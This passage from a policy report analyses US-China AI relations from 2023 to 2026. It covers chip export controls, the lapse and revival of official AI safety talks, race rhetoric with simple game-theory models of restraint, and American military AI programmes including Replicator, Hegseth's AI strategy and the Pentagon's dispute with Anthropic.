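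China also began turning down American chips. In July 2025, the month the H20 became available again, the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoors" in the chip. Nvidia denied there were any. Regulators then banned imports of the H20 and another downgraded Nvidia chip, according to the Institute for Progress.

Chinese opinion on the H200 was split. Companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance wanted it, and Wang and Delach found that state media admitted China lacked high-end computing power. But much official commentary opposed relying on a supply that Washington could cut off, with the H20 as the best example. Writers also feared that imports would take customers from Chinese chipmakers, and that engineers who kept writing for Nvidia's software would find it hard to switch later.

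Early in 2026, Beijing authorised three companies to buy 400,000 H200 chips and considered requiring buyers to purchase a quota of Chinese chips with each order. By late May, Nvidia had still not delivered any H200s, according to Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026). The US State Department had also contributed to the delay by pressing for tighter terms in February.

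It is hard to say how much of this refusal was conviction rather than bargaining. The Institute for Progress estimates that China's factories made only 1% to 4% as many AI chips as America's suppliers in 2025, so turning away imports was a real sacrifice. That suggests Beijing took the danger of dependence seriously.

### Military-civil fusion or containment?

The bureau made the American case in its 2022 rule, saying that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to speed up military planning and logistics, to improve radar, jamming and autonomous systems, and to design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles. It also cited surveillance and human rights. In 2023 it added automatic target recognition, unmanned combat systems and cyberattacks to the uses it feared.

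US rules already prohibited sales to the Chinese armed forces. The bureau went further and controlled the chips themselves, whoever the customer was, because of "military-civil fusion", a Chinese strategy for removing the barriers that separate civilian research and business from the armed forces and their suppliers. A civilian company might pass its chips or its models to the army, so the buyer's identity was little evidence of who would end up using them.

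The public evidence of Chinese military use is better for supercomputers than for AI chips. The rule cites 28 Chinese organisations already on the bureau's trade blacklist. Four were involved with supercomputers that officials believed China used in nuclear weapons work, and five others worked on the fastest supercomputers and had military ties. For AI chips, the bureau mostly asserts military use. Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Consequences of Exporting Nvidia's H200 Chips to China* that research shows the Chinese military actively seeking Nvidia chips, but he did not identify the research. The claim is plausible, since any modern military would want them, but it does not show how much the controls have slowed the Chinese military.

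China's government sees the controls as containment of its whole economy, as Xi had told Biden at Woodside. The best evidence for this view comes from Americans. In the same Council on Foreign Relations collection, Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, describes American policy since 2022 as keeping "as large of a lead as possible" over China in AI. The bureau listed China's ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030 among its concerns, although that goal is as much economic as military. In the 2026 rule, the bureau wrote that the conditions were meant to keep the buyer's country from exceeding the computing capabilities of the United States, and it did not limit this to military computing. In 2023, the presumption of denial for A100s applied to Chinese civilian buyers such as hospitals as well as to missile designers.

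The Chinese reading does not fully fit the 2023 rule, which exempted chips that scored under 4,800 and were not made for data centres, so most consumer products stayed on sale. A government trying to stop all civilian development would have set the threshold much lower.

The two accounts are compatible. American officials had a military concern, but they tried to slow Chinese AI as a whole because they did not think they could separate its military part, and their motive makes little difference to Chinese companies that can't buy chips.

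The decision to allow H200 sales to China weakened the American case for the controls. Exporters must now certify that their customers are not military users, but the bureau had distrusted such assurances because of China's military-civil fusion policy. The government's quarter share of the revenue is also hard to reconcile with the claim that the chips endanger American soldiers. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, and Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, defended the sales by arguing that they would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Chinese commentators had been warning of that dependence.

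### Did the controls block cooperation?

Up to the end of 2025, the talks did not follow a pattern of failing when Washington tightened the controls and recovering when it relaxed them. They should have followed that pattern if the controls had made cooperation impossible.

| Date | Chip controls | Official talks on AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First controls | None yet |
| October to November 2023 | Tightened | Presidents agree at Woodside to hold talks |
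| May 2024 | In force | Geneva meeting |
| August 2024 | In force | China announces agreement in principle on a second round |
| November 2024 | In force | Lima statement on nuclear weapons |
| December 2024 | Tightened | None |
| April 2025 | H20 sales halted | None |
| July to December 2025 | Relaxed for the H20, then the H200 | None |

The two governments made all their progress on AI in this period while strict chip controls were in place. At Woodside, Xi agreed to the talks about three weeks after the 2023 rule was published, and he accepted the Lima sentence on human control over the use of nuclear weapons while the whole rule was still in force. Washington later let China buy chips six times as powerful as those it had previously allowed, and no meeting followed that year.

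This test is crude because a new president took office in the middle of it and started a tariff war, which could also explain the silence of 2025. The US also relaxed its controls erratically. It banned the H20 and then allowed it again within months, so Chinese officials had little reason to treat the H200 decision as goodwill. The presidents agreed to restart the AI dialogue in May 2026, five months after that decision, which could be read as evidence that chips had been the obstacle. But the US trade representative said at the time that chip controls were "not a major topic" of the meeting, according to the Fudan article, and no H200s had arrived in China.

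The controls explain China's agenda in Geneva and probably the kind of agreement that was possible. Keeping a human in charge of nuclear weapons sets neither country back in the AI competition, but a limit on frontier models would have. Sullivan said the Chinese saw proposals for such limits as a trap. There might have been a second round in 2024 without the controls, but nothing in the record proves it.

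### Should safety talks leave chips out?

MacCarthy and Schonander want to keep chips and safety separate, and they think the two governments should not negotiate at all in the safety channel. Specialists would compare how they test models for dangerous abilities in hacking or weapons-making, and each government would use what it learned for its own reasons. China does not need concessions to stop criminals from using a Chinese model to attack Chinese banks. MacCarthy and Schonander use the Lima statement as their example because neither president made human control conditional on the other's promise.

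They think Washington should keep the same separation and not use the talks to slow the development of Chinese models or to press Chinese companies to stop releasing models that anyone can download. McGuire, who wants tighter chip controls, also thinks the talks should exclude them, and that tightening them would not rule out cooperation on safety. But MacCarthy and Schonander quote him as hoping for safety agreements that would place "some constraints on China's development of AI" and only "modest constraints" on American capabilities. Such lopsided goals would only feed Beijing's suspicion of a trap.

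There is also a practical case for keeping safety talks separate from chip controls. Washington changed its chip policy repeatedly in 2025, under pressure from Congress, Nvidia and the trade negotiations, and a safety channel tied to that policy would have broken down with every change.

Beijing still has reasons to refuse to separate AI talks from chip controls. In 2024 it was the Americans who felt urgency about runaway AI, so they valued China's attention to the issue, and separating the two would mean China giving that attention with nothing in return. The Fudan article argues instead that chips are the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in talks on AI. This argument has some merit, because customs officers can count chips more easily than anyone can check a promise about how a laboratory trains its models.

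Whether the two countries can keep chips out of the talks depends on what the talks are for. Both gain from an exchange about hackers, terrorists or accidents, which need not cover chips. Talks on a ceiling for how powerful models may become would soon have to cover chips, because the number a country has determines how much it would give up by accepting the ceiling, and counting them would be one of the few ways to check compliance.

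By the end of 2025, trading chip access for safety commitments looked harder than it had in 2024, when Washington would not consider it. Trump had agreed to allow H200 sales to China for a share of the revenue, without getting a safety commitment from China. China had also started telling its companies to do without the weaker chips that Washington was willing to sell, so the United States had less to offer unless it offered Blackwell chips.

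## 2025 to early 2026, no official talks and the language of a race

American and Chinese officials bargained over chips throughout 2025 but held no formal meetings on the risks of AI. The Geneva meeting was still the only such meeting when the two presidents agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, by Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that works on AI safety. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described the talks planned for that September as the first official AI dialogue under Trump.

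### Contacts between January 2025 and March 2026

During the transition, Jake Sullivan urged Trump's incoming team to continue the dialogue. He told the Los Angeles Times that his successors had a "far more laissez-faire" view and didn't seem particularly interested. In April 2025, Sandia National Laboratories noted that the new administration had not said whether it would continue the talks.

Trump and Xi spoke by phone for about 90 minutes on 5 June 2025. China asked Washington to roll back its latest restrictions, including those on chips, according to *Pacific Dialogue*, a timeline in the Chinese state magazine *Beijing Review*.

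The presidents met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October, for the first time since Trump's return to office. Xi brought up AI, but there is no sign that they discussed its risks. According to the Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), Xi saw "good potential" for the two countries to work together on AI, illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering and infectious diseases, and wanted the responsible departments to talk more. The ministry attributed these views only to Xi, and its sentence on what both presidents had agreed covered trade, energy and exchanges between people, but not AI.

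The White House's account, *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), covers fentanyl, soybeans, rare earths, shipping and Chinese investigations of American chip companies, but not AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Trump said afterwards he had discussed chip sales with Xi and that China would talk to Nvidia about buying chips. Concordia AI suggested in *AI Safety in China #23* that Xi's remark might mean Beijing wanted to resume the dialogue begun in Geneva, but if it was an offer, Washington did not take it up that winter.

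China was willing to hold official talks on AI with another Western government, and opened a formal dialogue with the United Kingdom in 2025, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #21*. Prominent Chinese scholars also kept raising the subject in public. Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences called for the official US-China dialogue to resume at Davos in January 2026, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, urged cooperation on catastrophic risks at the Munich Security Conference in February. Neither spoke for the government, but they probably would not have said this abroad if Beijing had objected.

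Unofficial contacts continued. In July 2025 the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading scientists, gathered in Shanghai to discuss AI systems that deceive people. Brookings and Tsinghua updated their glossary in January 2026. On 10 March 2026, researchers from the American group that runs the dialogues compared the two countries' rules for frontier models with scholars at Fudan University. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a prize essay by Yaqi Li, argues that such research cooperation grew during the freeze because private foundations pay for it and no president has to approve it. Li concedes that the main weakness of this cooperation is that the Americans who attend these meetings mostly belong to different professional circles from those who brief Congress on China.

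A separate unofficial dialogue on the digital economy met in October 2025. Its American and Chinese members described the relationship as a mixture of "interdependence, competition, cooperation, and rivalry", according to the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations (2025). By then, US officials were describing it only in terms of competition.

### From a "Manhattan Project" to a plan for victory

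Three days after the Lima summit, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, asked Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI, or AI at least as capable as people. The government would sign multiyear contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It would also give orders for their supplies the Pentagon's top priority rating, which moves them to the front of a manufacturer's queue. The program was the first of 32 recommendations in the commission's *Comprehensive List of the Commission's 2024 Recommendations* (2024), none of which proposed talking to China about AI.

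The commission cannot make policy, and Congress did not create the programme. But its members' views reflected the political mood. Axios (2025) interviewed two members that February and found a broad desire in both parties to outcompete China.

Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI safety within hours of taking office. Three days later, in the White House's *Executive Order 14179* (2025), he made it American policy "to sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and gave officials 180 days to write a plan for achieving it. The order doesn't mention China or a race. Sandia's analysts thought it had a similar purpose to Trump's first-term orders, which also aimed to keep the United States ahead by removing regulatory barriers.

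Vice President JD Vance was blunter at an international AI summit in Paris on 11 February. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," he said, adding that building power plants and chip factories would win it, The Washington Times (2025) reported. He also said some authoritarian regimes had stolen AI and used it to strengthen their armed forces and surveillance, and promised to block such efforts "full stop", according to Grabien's *VP Vance at the AI Action Summit in Paris*. The United States and the United Kingdom then refused to sign the summit's declaration. Sandia noted that Vance still welcomed an international regime that "fosters the creation of AI technology, rather than strangles it".

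*Winning the Race*, the plan that Trump had ordered, came out on 23 July 2025. It said that the United States was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and that whoever had the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. It compared this to winning the space race, Asia Times reported. In the introduction, which Ernest Chiang reproduces on his website, three of Trump's senior officials called the plan "our roadmap to victory". One of them was Marco Rubio, who as secretary of state and acting national security adviser held both of the offices that had led the American side in Geneva.

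The diplomacy chapter of the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* is about allies. Its headings include exporting American AI to partners and countering Chinese influence in international bodies. The plan still covers safety. According to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, it also gives priority to research on how models work, tests of their abilities and protection against biological threats. The Americans had wanted to discuss subjects like these in Geneva, and the administration now meant to pursue them at home and with allies.

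### What DeepSeek changed

On 20 January 2025, the day of Trump's inauguration, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model trained to work through problems step by step. It came close to the best American models of its kind, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek said it had spent far less on training than American companies typically did. A week later, Nvidia's share price fell 17%, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry.

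Some Americans concluded that export controls on chips did not work, since a Chinese laboratory could do this under them, while others concluded that the controls were too loose. The administration acted on both views within the year. It halted sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April and allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in December, though it had other reasons for each decision.

R1 also gave people arguments for and against resuming the talks. Li argues that as the two countries' models become more alike, both are exposed to the same failures and each has more use for what the other knows about them. But a country with a narrow lead loses more by pausing than one that is years ahead, and Sandia's analysts thought R1 had intensified what others were calling an AI arms race. The argument against resuming talks clearly had more influence in Washington in 2025.

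The release seems to have raised both ambition and concern in Beijing. According to the Carnegie Endowment, China put more emphasis on AI as a source of growth after January and kept pursuing self-sufficiency, but its officials and experts also began to discuss catastrophic risks more concretely. In February, a group of Chinese institutions launched a counterpart to the AI safety institutes in London and Washington, four months before the American institute dropped "safety" from its name.

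### China's language of self-reliance

In April 2025, Xi told a study session of the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that China should face up to its gaps in AI, rely on its own strength and keep the initiative in developing and governing the technology. A country can stop depending on foreign chips without overtaking its rivals, but self-reliance is still a competitive goal, and American export controls are the main reason it is urgent.

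That month, Xi also called for ways to respond to AI emergencies. A Chinese standards body followed in September with guidelines that sort AI incidents into four severity levels and tell companies when to notify regulators, Concordia AI reported. The guidelines deal mostly with familiar problems such as data leaks and cyberattacks, not loss of control.

China talked about cooperation in its diplomacy. Three days after the White House published *Winning the Race*, Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai, where China released a Global AI Governance Action Plan, according to Concordia AI's *World AI Conference Recap* (2025). The plan treats the United Nations as the main channel for AI rules and promises help to developing countries. Li also proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, tentatively based in Shanghai. Xi promoted it that autumn at the Asia-Pacific Economic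 Cooperation (APEC) summit, where the United States skipped the leaders' session, according to *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Twenty-nine countries had signed up to the organization by July 2026.

At the UN Security Council on 24 September 2025, Ma Zhaoxu, a Chinese vice foreign minister, asked the major powers to prevent an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons and to keep AI under human control at all times. At the same meeting, Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said the United States would "totally reject" attempts by international bodies to control AI centrally, Concordia AI reported.

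| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Aim at home | "Global AI dominance" | Self-reliance |
| Aim abroad | An alliance that uses American AI | AI that should "benefit people of all countries and regions" |
| Who sets the rules | Whoever has the largest AI ecosystem | The UN, with a new organisation in Shanghai alongside it |
| The other country | A rival to beat and to stop from "free-riding" | A partner in public, and a source of unfair restrictions |

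China's language is friendlier but also strategic. An organisation based in Shanghai would give Beijing a say in other countries' rules, much as exporting American models would give Washington one. Ma's appeal is also somewhat at odds with China's position in the UN weapons talks, where China proposes a ban that would cover almost no weapons.

David Edelman, the Brookings team member who has worked in government, doubts that the race explains most American policy. In a Brookings discussion, he said people in both countries use the idea to advance other objectives. He thought this was truer of the United States, and saw the race as "more baked into the dynamic in China". If Edelman is right, Chinese officials may think in terms of a race even though their speeches don't use the word.

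### Two games

A simple game helps test the claim that a country that shows restraint will lose. Suppose each government chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to race ahead with more powerful models or hold back until it has tested them properly. The table shows how much each outcome is worth to one country under two different assumptions, with higher numbers being better. The other country faces the same numbers.

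| What happens | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| Both restrain | 3 | 4 |
| It races, the other restrains | 4 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It restrains, the other races | 1 | 1 |

In the first game, each country does better by racing, whatever the other does. If China holds back, the United States gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If China races, the United States gets 2 by racing and 1 by holding back. China faces the same payoffs, so both race and get 2 each, although each would get 3 if both held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma. Reassurance does not solve it, because the United States would gain by racing even if it were certain that China would hold back.

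The second game differs only in that restraining together is now better than racing alone. A government might see it that way if it feared that a rushed model could escape control and do harm everywhere, including at home. What it should do now depends on what it expects. If *p* is the chance that the other side restrains, the average results are:

Restrain: 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*) = 1 + 3*p*

Race: 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

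Restraint and racing are worth the same when *p* is 50%, and restraint is worth more when *p* is higher. At 70%, restraint is worth 3.1 and racing 2.7, while at 30%, restraint is worth 1.9 and racing 2.3. Two governments that both want restraint could therefore still race if each thought the other had only a 40% chance of choosing it. Talks could prevent this if they raised both estimates to 60%, for example by letting each side see how the other tests its models.

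The first game needs enforcement. Suppose the two countries sign a deal that penalizes either one if it is caught racing while the other restrains itself. Cheating is then worth 4 minus the penalty times the chance of being caught, and it stops being attractive once that product is more than 1. If inspectors catch half of all cheating, the penalty has to be above 2. If they catch a tenth, it has to be above 10, which is more than everything at stake in the game. Verification matters because poor detection requires penalties that no government would accept or carry out.

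Even with enforcement, each side needs some trust in the other. If the expected penalty for racing is 2, racing yields 2 whatever the other side does, while restraint yields 3 if the other side also restrains and 1 if it races. Enforcement therefore makes the first game much like the second, and restraint is again the better choice only if the other side is more than 50% likely to restrain.

Repetition can also make restraint worthwhile. Suppose the countries play the first game repeatedly, and a country that has been cheated races in every later round. The cheat gains 1 immediately but loses 1 in each later round, because both sides then get 2 instead of 3. Cheating brings no net gain if the cheat can expect at least one more round on average, which happens when each round has at least a 50% chance of leading to another.

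The incentive to cheat therefore depends on whether one side can win the race for good. Many in the American industry believe that the first company to build AGI will have a system that keeps improving itself and leaves every competitor behind, the Los Angeles Times reported. If so, a country that cheats has nothing to lose, because there are no later rounds. But if the lead keeps changing hands over a long contest, both countries have to live with the consequences of cheating.

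The two games model only whether a country benefits from restraint, and the Americans did not have to restrain themselves to attend the Geneva meeting. Neither game describes the Lima statement, because a country gains nothing by handing its nuclear decisions to AI when its rival does not. The argument that restraint loses the race is a serious objection to limits on frontier models but a weak reason not to talk.

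### Does the race framing describe China?

Critics say the United States and China have different goals, with the United States pursuing AGI while China spreads existing AI through factories, robots and the rest of its economy. Scott Kennedy of CSIS told the newspaper that the Chinese see "no single race, but multiple races". Sullivan broadly agrees, and this difference would explain why the Chinese officials in Geneva showed so little interest in runaway AI. According to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24*, a major think tank linked to the Chinese state ranked loss of control over AGI as a medium-to-low priority in a late 2025 report, because it thought the danger unlikely in the near term.

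Company valuations also support this view, though they are better evidence of what Chinese companies can afford than of what they want. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment told the Los Angeles Times that investors valued OpenAI at close to $800 billion and the leading Chinese AI companies on the stock market at about $20 billion. Daniel Remler, the former State Department official, blamed China's lag on a shortage of computing power, which is also better evidence of what Chinese companies can do than of what they want to do. He said the heads of top Chinese laboratories complained openly of the shortage, and that some feared they would never catch up. No Chinese statement about priorities could change the minds of the many Americans who, Sheehan said, are so sure of AGI's importance that they suspect China of hiding a secret programme "in the mountains somewhere".

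Another criticism is that the race framing creates the race it describes. Concordia AI reported that Xiao Qian of Tsinghua argued in May 2026 that the framing weakens incentives for safety and increases mistrust, and that Cai Cuihong of Fudan argued that either side makes both less secure by seeking safety in a technological lead. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, a technology executive, called the belief that China would not slow down if America did "complete BS".

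The second game shows how this could happen. An American speech about victory lowers China's estimate of the chance that Washington will hold back, and if the estimate falls below 50%, China races too. But there is little evidence that this happened in 2025. China was pursuing self-sufficiency well before Trump's order, and the chip controls gave it a more concrete reason to do so than any speech. Graylin may be right about China, but Beijing has not publicly offered to slow down, so his claim has not been tested that way.

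Some of the people who spread the idea of an AI race also stood to gain from it, which is a good reason to check what they said carefully but doesn't make their claims false. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes technology and defence companies warning officials about China while seeking a larger role for AI in the armed forces. The Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Alex Karp, chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI software to armed forces, argued that either America or its adversaries would "own AI". An adviser to Karp also sat on the commission that proposed a Manhattan Project for AI.

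Defenders of the race framing reply that a gap in capability has military consequences whatever China intends. Sullivan pointed out in a January 2026 essay that the same AI model can advance science and help to deliver "terrifying lethal effects", whereas the line between nuclear power and nuclear weapons is fairly clear. Even if China cared only about factories and robots, it would still end up with models and machines that its army could use. The announcement of Anthropic's Mythos model in April 2026 made this less hypothetical. Many in industry and government regarded Mythos as an unprecedented cyberweapon because it could break into the systems of governments, banks and hospitals.

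It is also unsafe to rely on Chinese developers' promises. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, none of the Chinese companies that signed safety commitments in Seoul in 2024 had fulfilled them by October 2025, though compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

The strongest argument for staying ahead is military. Either government would be reckless to ignore a rival that could find and exploit software flaws much faster than the government could fix them. But this argument doesn't depend on the race having a single finish line, and it isn't a reason to avoid talks. Sullivan, who worked to keep the American lead, argues that diplomacy is necessary because the competition is so intense.

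### Six explanations for the gap

The simplest explanation is the change of government. The best evidence is Sullivan's account of the transition and the new administration's silence about the dialogue in its first months. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* adds that many people had expected Trump to restart the talks, but his government stayed "relatively lukewarm". However, the change of government cannot explain why the two sides, which had agreed in principle to a second round, did not hold it in the five months before the inauguration.

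The two governments have distrusted each other for years. Jay Kimmel, a former US diplomat, recalls that in 2015 they promised not to steal commercial secrets by hacking, and that the promise soon broke down because neither trusted the other to judge its intentions. During the crisis over a Chinese spy balloon in February 2023, the US defence secretary called his Chinese counterpart on an emergency line, but the Chinese army did not put the call through. According to the Los Angeles Times, Washington now believes that earlier agreements with China on trade and hacking put American companies at a disadvantage. Still, distrust was hardly lower in 2024, when the governments met in Geneva and agreed on a statement on AI and nuclear weapons. The Brookings Institution says that "mutual interest, not mutual trust" has sustained its dialogue with Tsinghua University.

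Chips displaced AI risk as a subject when the two presidents spoke. China raised chips in the June call, and they were the part of AI that Trump said he had discussed in Busan. Geopolitechs likewise describes export controls and access to computing power as the real focus of US-China negotiations on AI in this period. This is good evidence that chips took up both governments' attention, but weaker evidence that they prevented a separate meeting on safety, since the Geneva meeting took place despite strict controls.

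People who compare AI with nuclear weapons focus most on verification, since software is much harder to inspect than missiles. Sullivan also pointed out in January 2026 that many competing American companies build the technology, so a deal between governments would have to bind firms that neither government runs. These are serious obstacles to a treaty, but the Lima statement included no verification, and officials can compare testing methods or agree on whom to call in an emergency without inspecting anything.

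One kind of explanation is that each government wants to keep its options open for military advantage. The American plan of July 2025 listed military benefits among the rewards of winning the AI race, and in December the United States voted against the UN resolution on AI in nuclear command while China abstained. Kimmel thinks China would rather catch up with the American nuclear arsenal than negotiate limits from behind, and that it may treat AI in the same way. The Los Angeles Times called an agreement to regulate how the two armed forces use AI "almost unfathomable", because trust is lowest and verification hardest in that area. These reasons may well explain why neither government proposed talks on weapons. But the two governments also held no talks on terrorists, hackers or accidents, which would not have threatened either country's military position.

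Finally, officials who believed in a race had little reason to hold talks. Aalok Mehta of CSIS said in May 2026 that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal talks with China on governing AI, because they believed that the winner would take everything. This explanation fits the lack of official talks in 2025 better than distrust or verification does, since those problems already existed in 2024. But the US was competing hard before Trump returned to office. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* names Sullivan among the main believers in cutting China off from key technologies, yet the Biden administration still held talks with China in Geneva. In May 2026, Trump agreed to new talks in the same week that he was still promising to win the AI race.

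## Military AI programmes in the United States and China, 2023 to 2026

The American and Chinese armed forces kept buying AI while their governments were not holding official talks on it. The American programmes are easier to follow because the Pentagon publishes budgets and strategies and answers to Congress. Evidence about China comes mostly from parades, state television, purchase notices and military journals, which reveal more about what its forces want than about what they have.

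### Replicator

On 28 August 2023, eleven weeks before Biden and Xi met at Woodside, the Pentagon launched Replicator, a plan to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems by August 2025. Deputy defence secretary Kathleen Hicks, who ran it, said it would help overcome China's advantage in "more ships, more missiles, more forces", according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2025).

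The systems were to be "attritable", meaning cheap enough for commanders to afford losing them. A defender who shoots down a $100,000 drone with a $1 million missile spends ten times what the drone cost. American forces have since had this problem. In the 2026 war with Iran, they used up hundreds of expensive interceptors against missiles and drones, according to Scripps News' *Hegseth announces a new drone command and cuts to 20% of generals*.

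The Pentagon kept most of its purchases under the programme secret but confirmed a few, including the Switchblade 600, a small flying munition that circles until its operator picks a target on a screen. Because the operator picks the target, the weapon counts as semi-autonomous under Directive 3000.09. Outsiders cannot tell how many of the undisclosed systems, if any, can choose targets for themselves.

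Replicator seems to have missed its deadline by a wide margin. According to DefenseScoop's *DOD touts ‘successful transition’ for Replicator initiative* (2025), T.S. Allen, who had directed its first phase, said his team had supplied "hundreds" of drones by the time he left in mid-2025, with thousands more on contract. The exact number is classified, according to The Washington Times (2025). The Department of War Office of Inspector General examined whether the chosen systems met the needs of American commanders in the Pacific, but its *Evaluation of the Replicator 1.1 Initiative’s Selected All-Domain, Attritable Autonomous Systems* (2025) is also classified.

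Some systems were unreliable, and others existed only as a concept when officials selected them, according to Wall Street Journal reporting summarised by Responsible Statecraft. The Pentagon also struggled to buy software that could command many different kinds of drones in one attack. Without such software, a thousand drones need nearly a thousand operators.

In *Move Fast and Scale*, Hicks and Sherman (2026) defend Replicator, the programme they helped create. They write that it was on schedule when they left office in January 2025, though they don't know what happened afterwards, that it cost only about $1 billion over two years, and that the Trump administration kept it going. The budget supports the last claim. Replicator passed to a new Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, for which the Pentagon requested about $54 billion for 2027, up from roughly $226 million, according to Inside Government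 Contracts' *The Pentagon’s New Sub-Unified Command for Autonomous Warfare* (2026).

### The January 2026 strategy

On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the whole Department of Defense, which the administration also calls the Department of War. In the memo (Department of War, 2026), he called military AI a race "for the foreseeable future" and concluded that "speed wins". The public text refers repeatedly to adversaries but does not name China.

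Hegseth ordered seven projects, each with one accountable leader and a first demonstration due within six months. In one, Swarm Forge, combat units and technology companies test new ways of fighting with AI. Another, Agent Network, develops AI agents for decisions "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it. A third, GenAI.mil, gives staff access to commercial frontier models, including Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to the Department of War's *War Department Launches AI Acceleration Strategy to Secure American Military AI Dominance*. It is meant for all three million of the department's civilian and military personnel.

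The strategy also changes how much checking a system gets before use. Hegseth wants new models in service within 30 days of their public release. He listed testing and certification among the possible "blockers" to remove, alongside slow contracting and hiring. He also set up a board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, not law, and the memo does not exempt it from the board's powers. There is no public evidence that the board has waived the directive's reviews.

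Hegseth wrote in the memo that moving too slowly is a bigger risk than "imperfect alignment". That statement would probably worry a Chinese reader more than the talk of a race. Alignment usually means getting an AI system to do what its makers and users intend. The memo applies his judgment both to software that drafts supply orders, where it is easy to defend because a clerk can correct a bad order, and to software that suggests targets, where it is much harder to defend.

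### The dispute with Anthropic

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, as afn.by's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам* reported. Anthropic was the first frontier developer to put its models on the government's classified networks. It refused to allow its model Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons.

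Hegseth's strategy made a conflict likely because it required contracts for AI services to allow "any lawful use" and required the department to use models free of suppliers' limits on lawful military applications. Anthropic was asking for a stricter rule than the Pentagon's own Directive 3000.09, which does not ban autonomous weapons. The company argued that current models were not reliable enough for such weapons, according to Outlook Business' *A US judge has blocked the Pentagon’s designation of Anthropic*.

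Anthropic would not give way, and on 27 February 2026 Trump and Hegseth announced that they would remove it from the government's supply chain. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk under two laws, ordered the removal of Anthropic's products from Pentagon systems within 180 days, and barred contractors from using them in defence work.

The courts split on the two designations. On 27 August a federal judge in California threw out one, because the law behind it concerns sabotage by an adversary and Anthropic had only enforced its contract terms in good faith. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The law behind that designation covers anyone who might "manipulate" a product, and the majority decided that training Claude to refuse certain tasks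 counted, whatever the motive. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon reasonably feared the company might alter Claude to block work the department considered necessary, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The Pentagon can therefore continue to exclude Claude, though Anthropic is considering a further appeal.

A reasonable case for the Pentagon is that an elected government should decide how its forces fight, and that a commander can't rely on software whose supplier might disagree with the mission. But a developer knows its model's weaknesses better than most customers do, and the ruling gives other companies a strong reason to keep doubts about their models out of their contracts. Any limit on American military AI that Beijing could count on will now have to come from the US government.

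### The Autonomous Warfare Command

Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026, the same month the two governments agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel. The command will buy drones and other robotic systems for all the services, train people to use them and support the regional commands that fight wars. The Pentagon has 11 combatant commands and last added one, Space Command, in 2019, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*.

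The Autonomous Warfare Command does not exist yet. Its target date is 1 October 2027, and the Pentagon still needs legislation from Congress (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Until then, a team called Project Agincourt will bring engineers and front-line troops together to try out new ways of buying weapons. Each service will also set up its own component of the command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*). Cancian (2026, *Reshaping Defense*) expects all the initiatives Hegseth announced that autumn to take a long time.

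Agincourt will test systems in realistic exercises and, "when possible", in combat, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). Forces in Ukraine have learned a lot from testing weapons in combat, but troops who do this may find some faults in a weapon after they have begun using it against people.

The department says an earlier programme, Drone Dominance, has delivered thousands of robotic systems to the Middle East for the war with Iran (*Hegseth Unveils Six Major Initiatives at Quantico Speech*, 2026). If so, wartime deliveries have reached the numbers that Replicator failed to reach in peacetime. The army's enthusiasm is uneven, though. Scripps News reported that shortly before Hegseth's speech, an American unit in Europe that specialised in drone warfare received orders to become ordinary infantry again.

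### Intelligentized warfare

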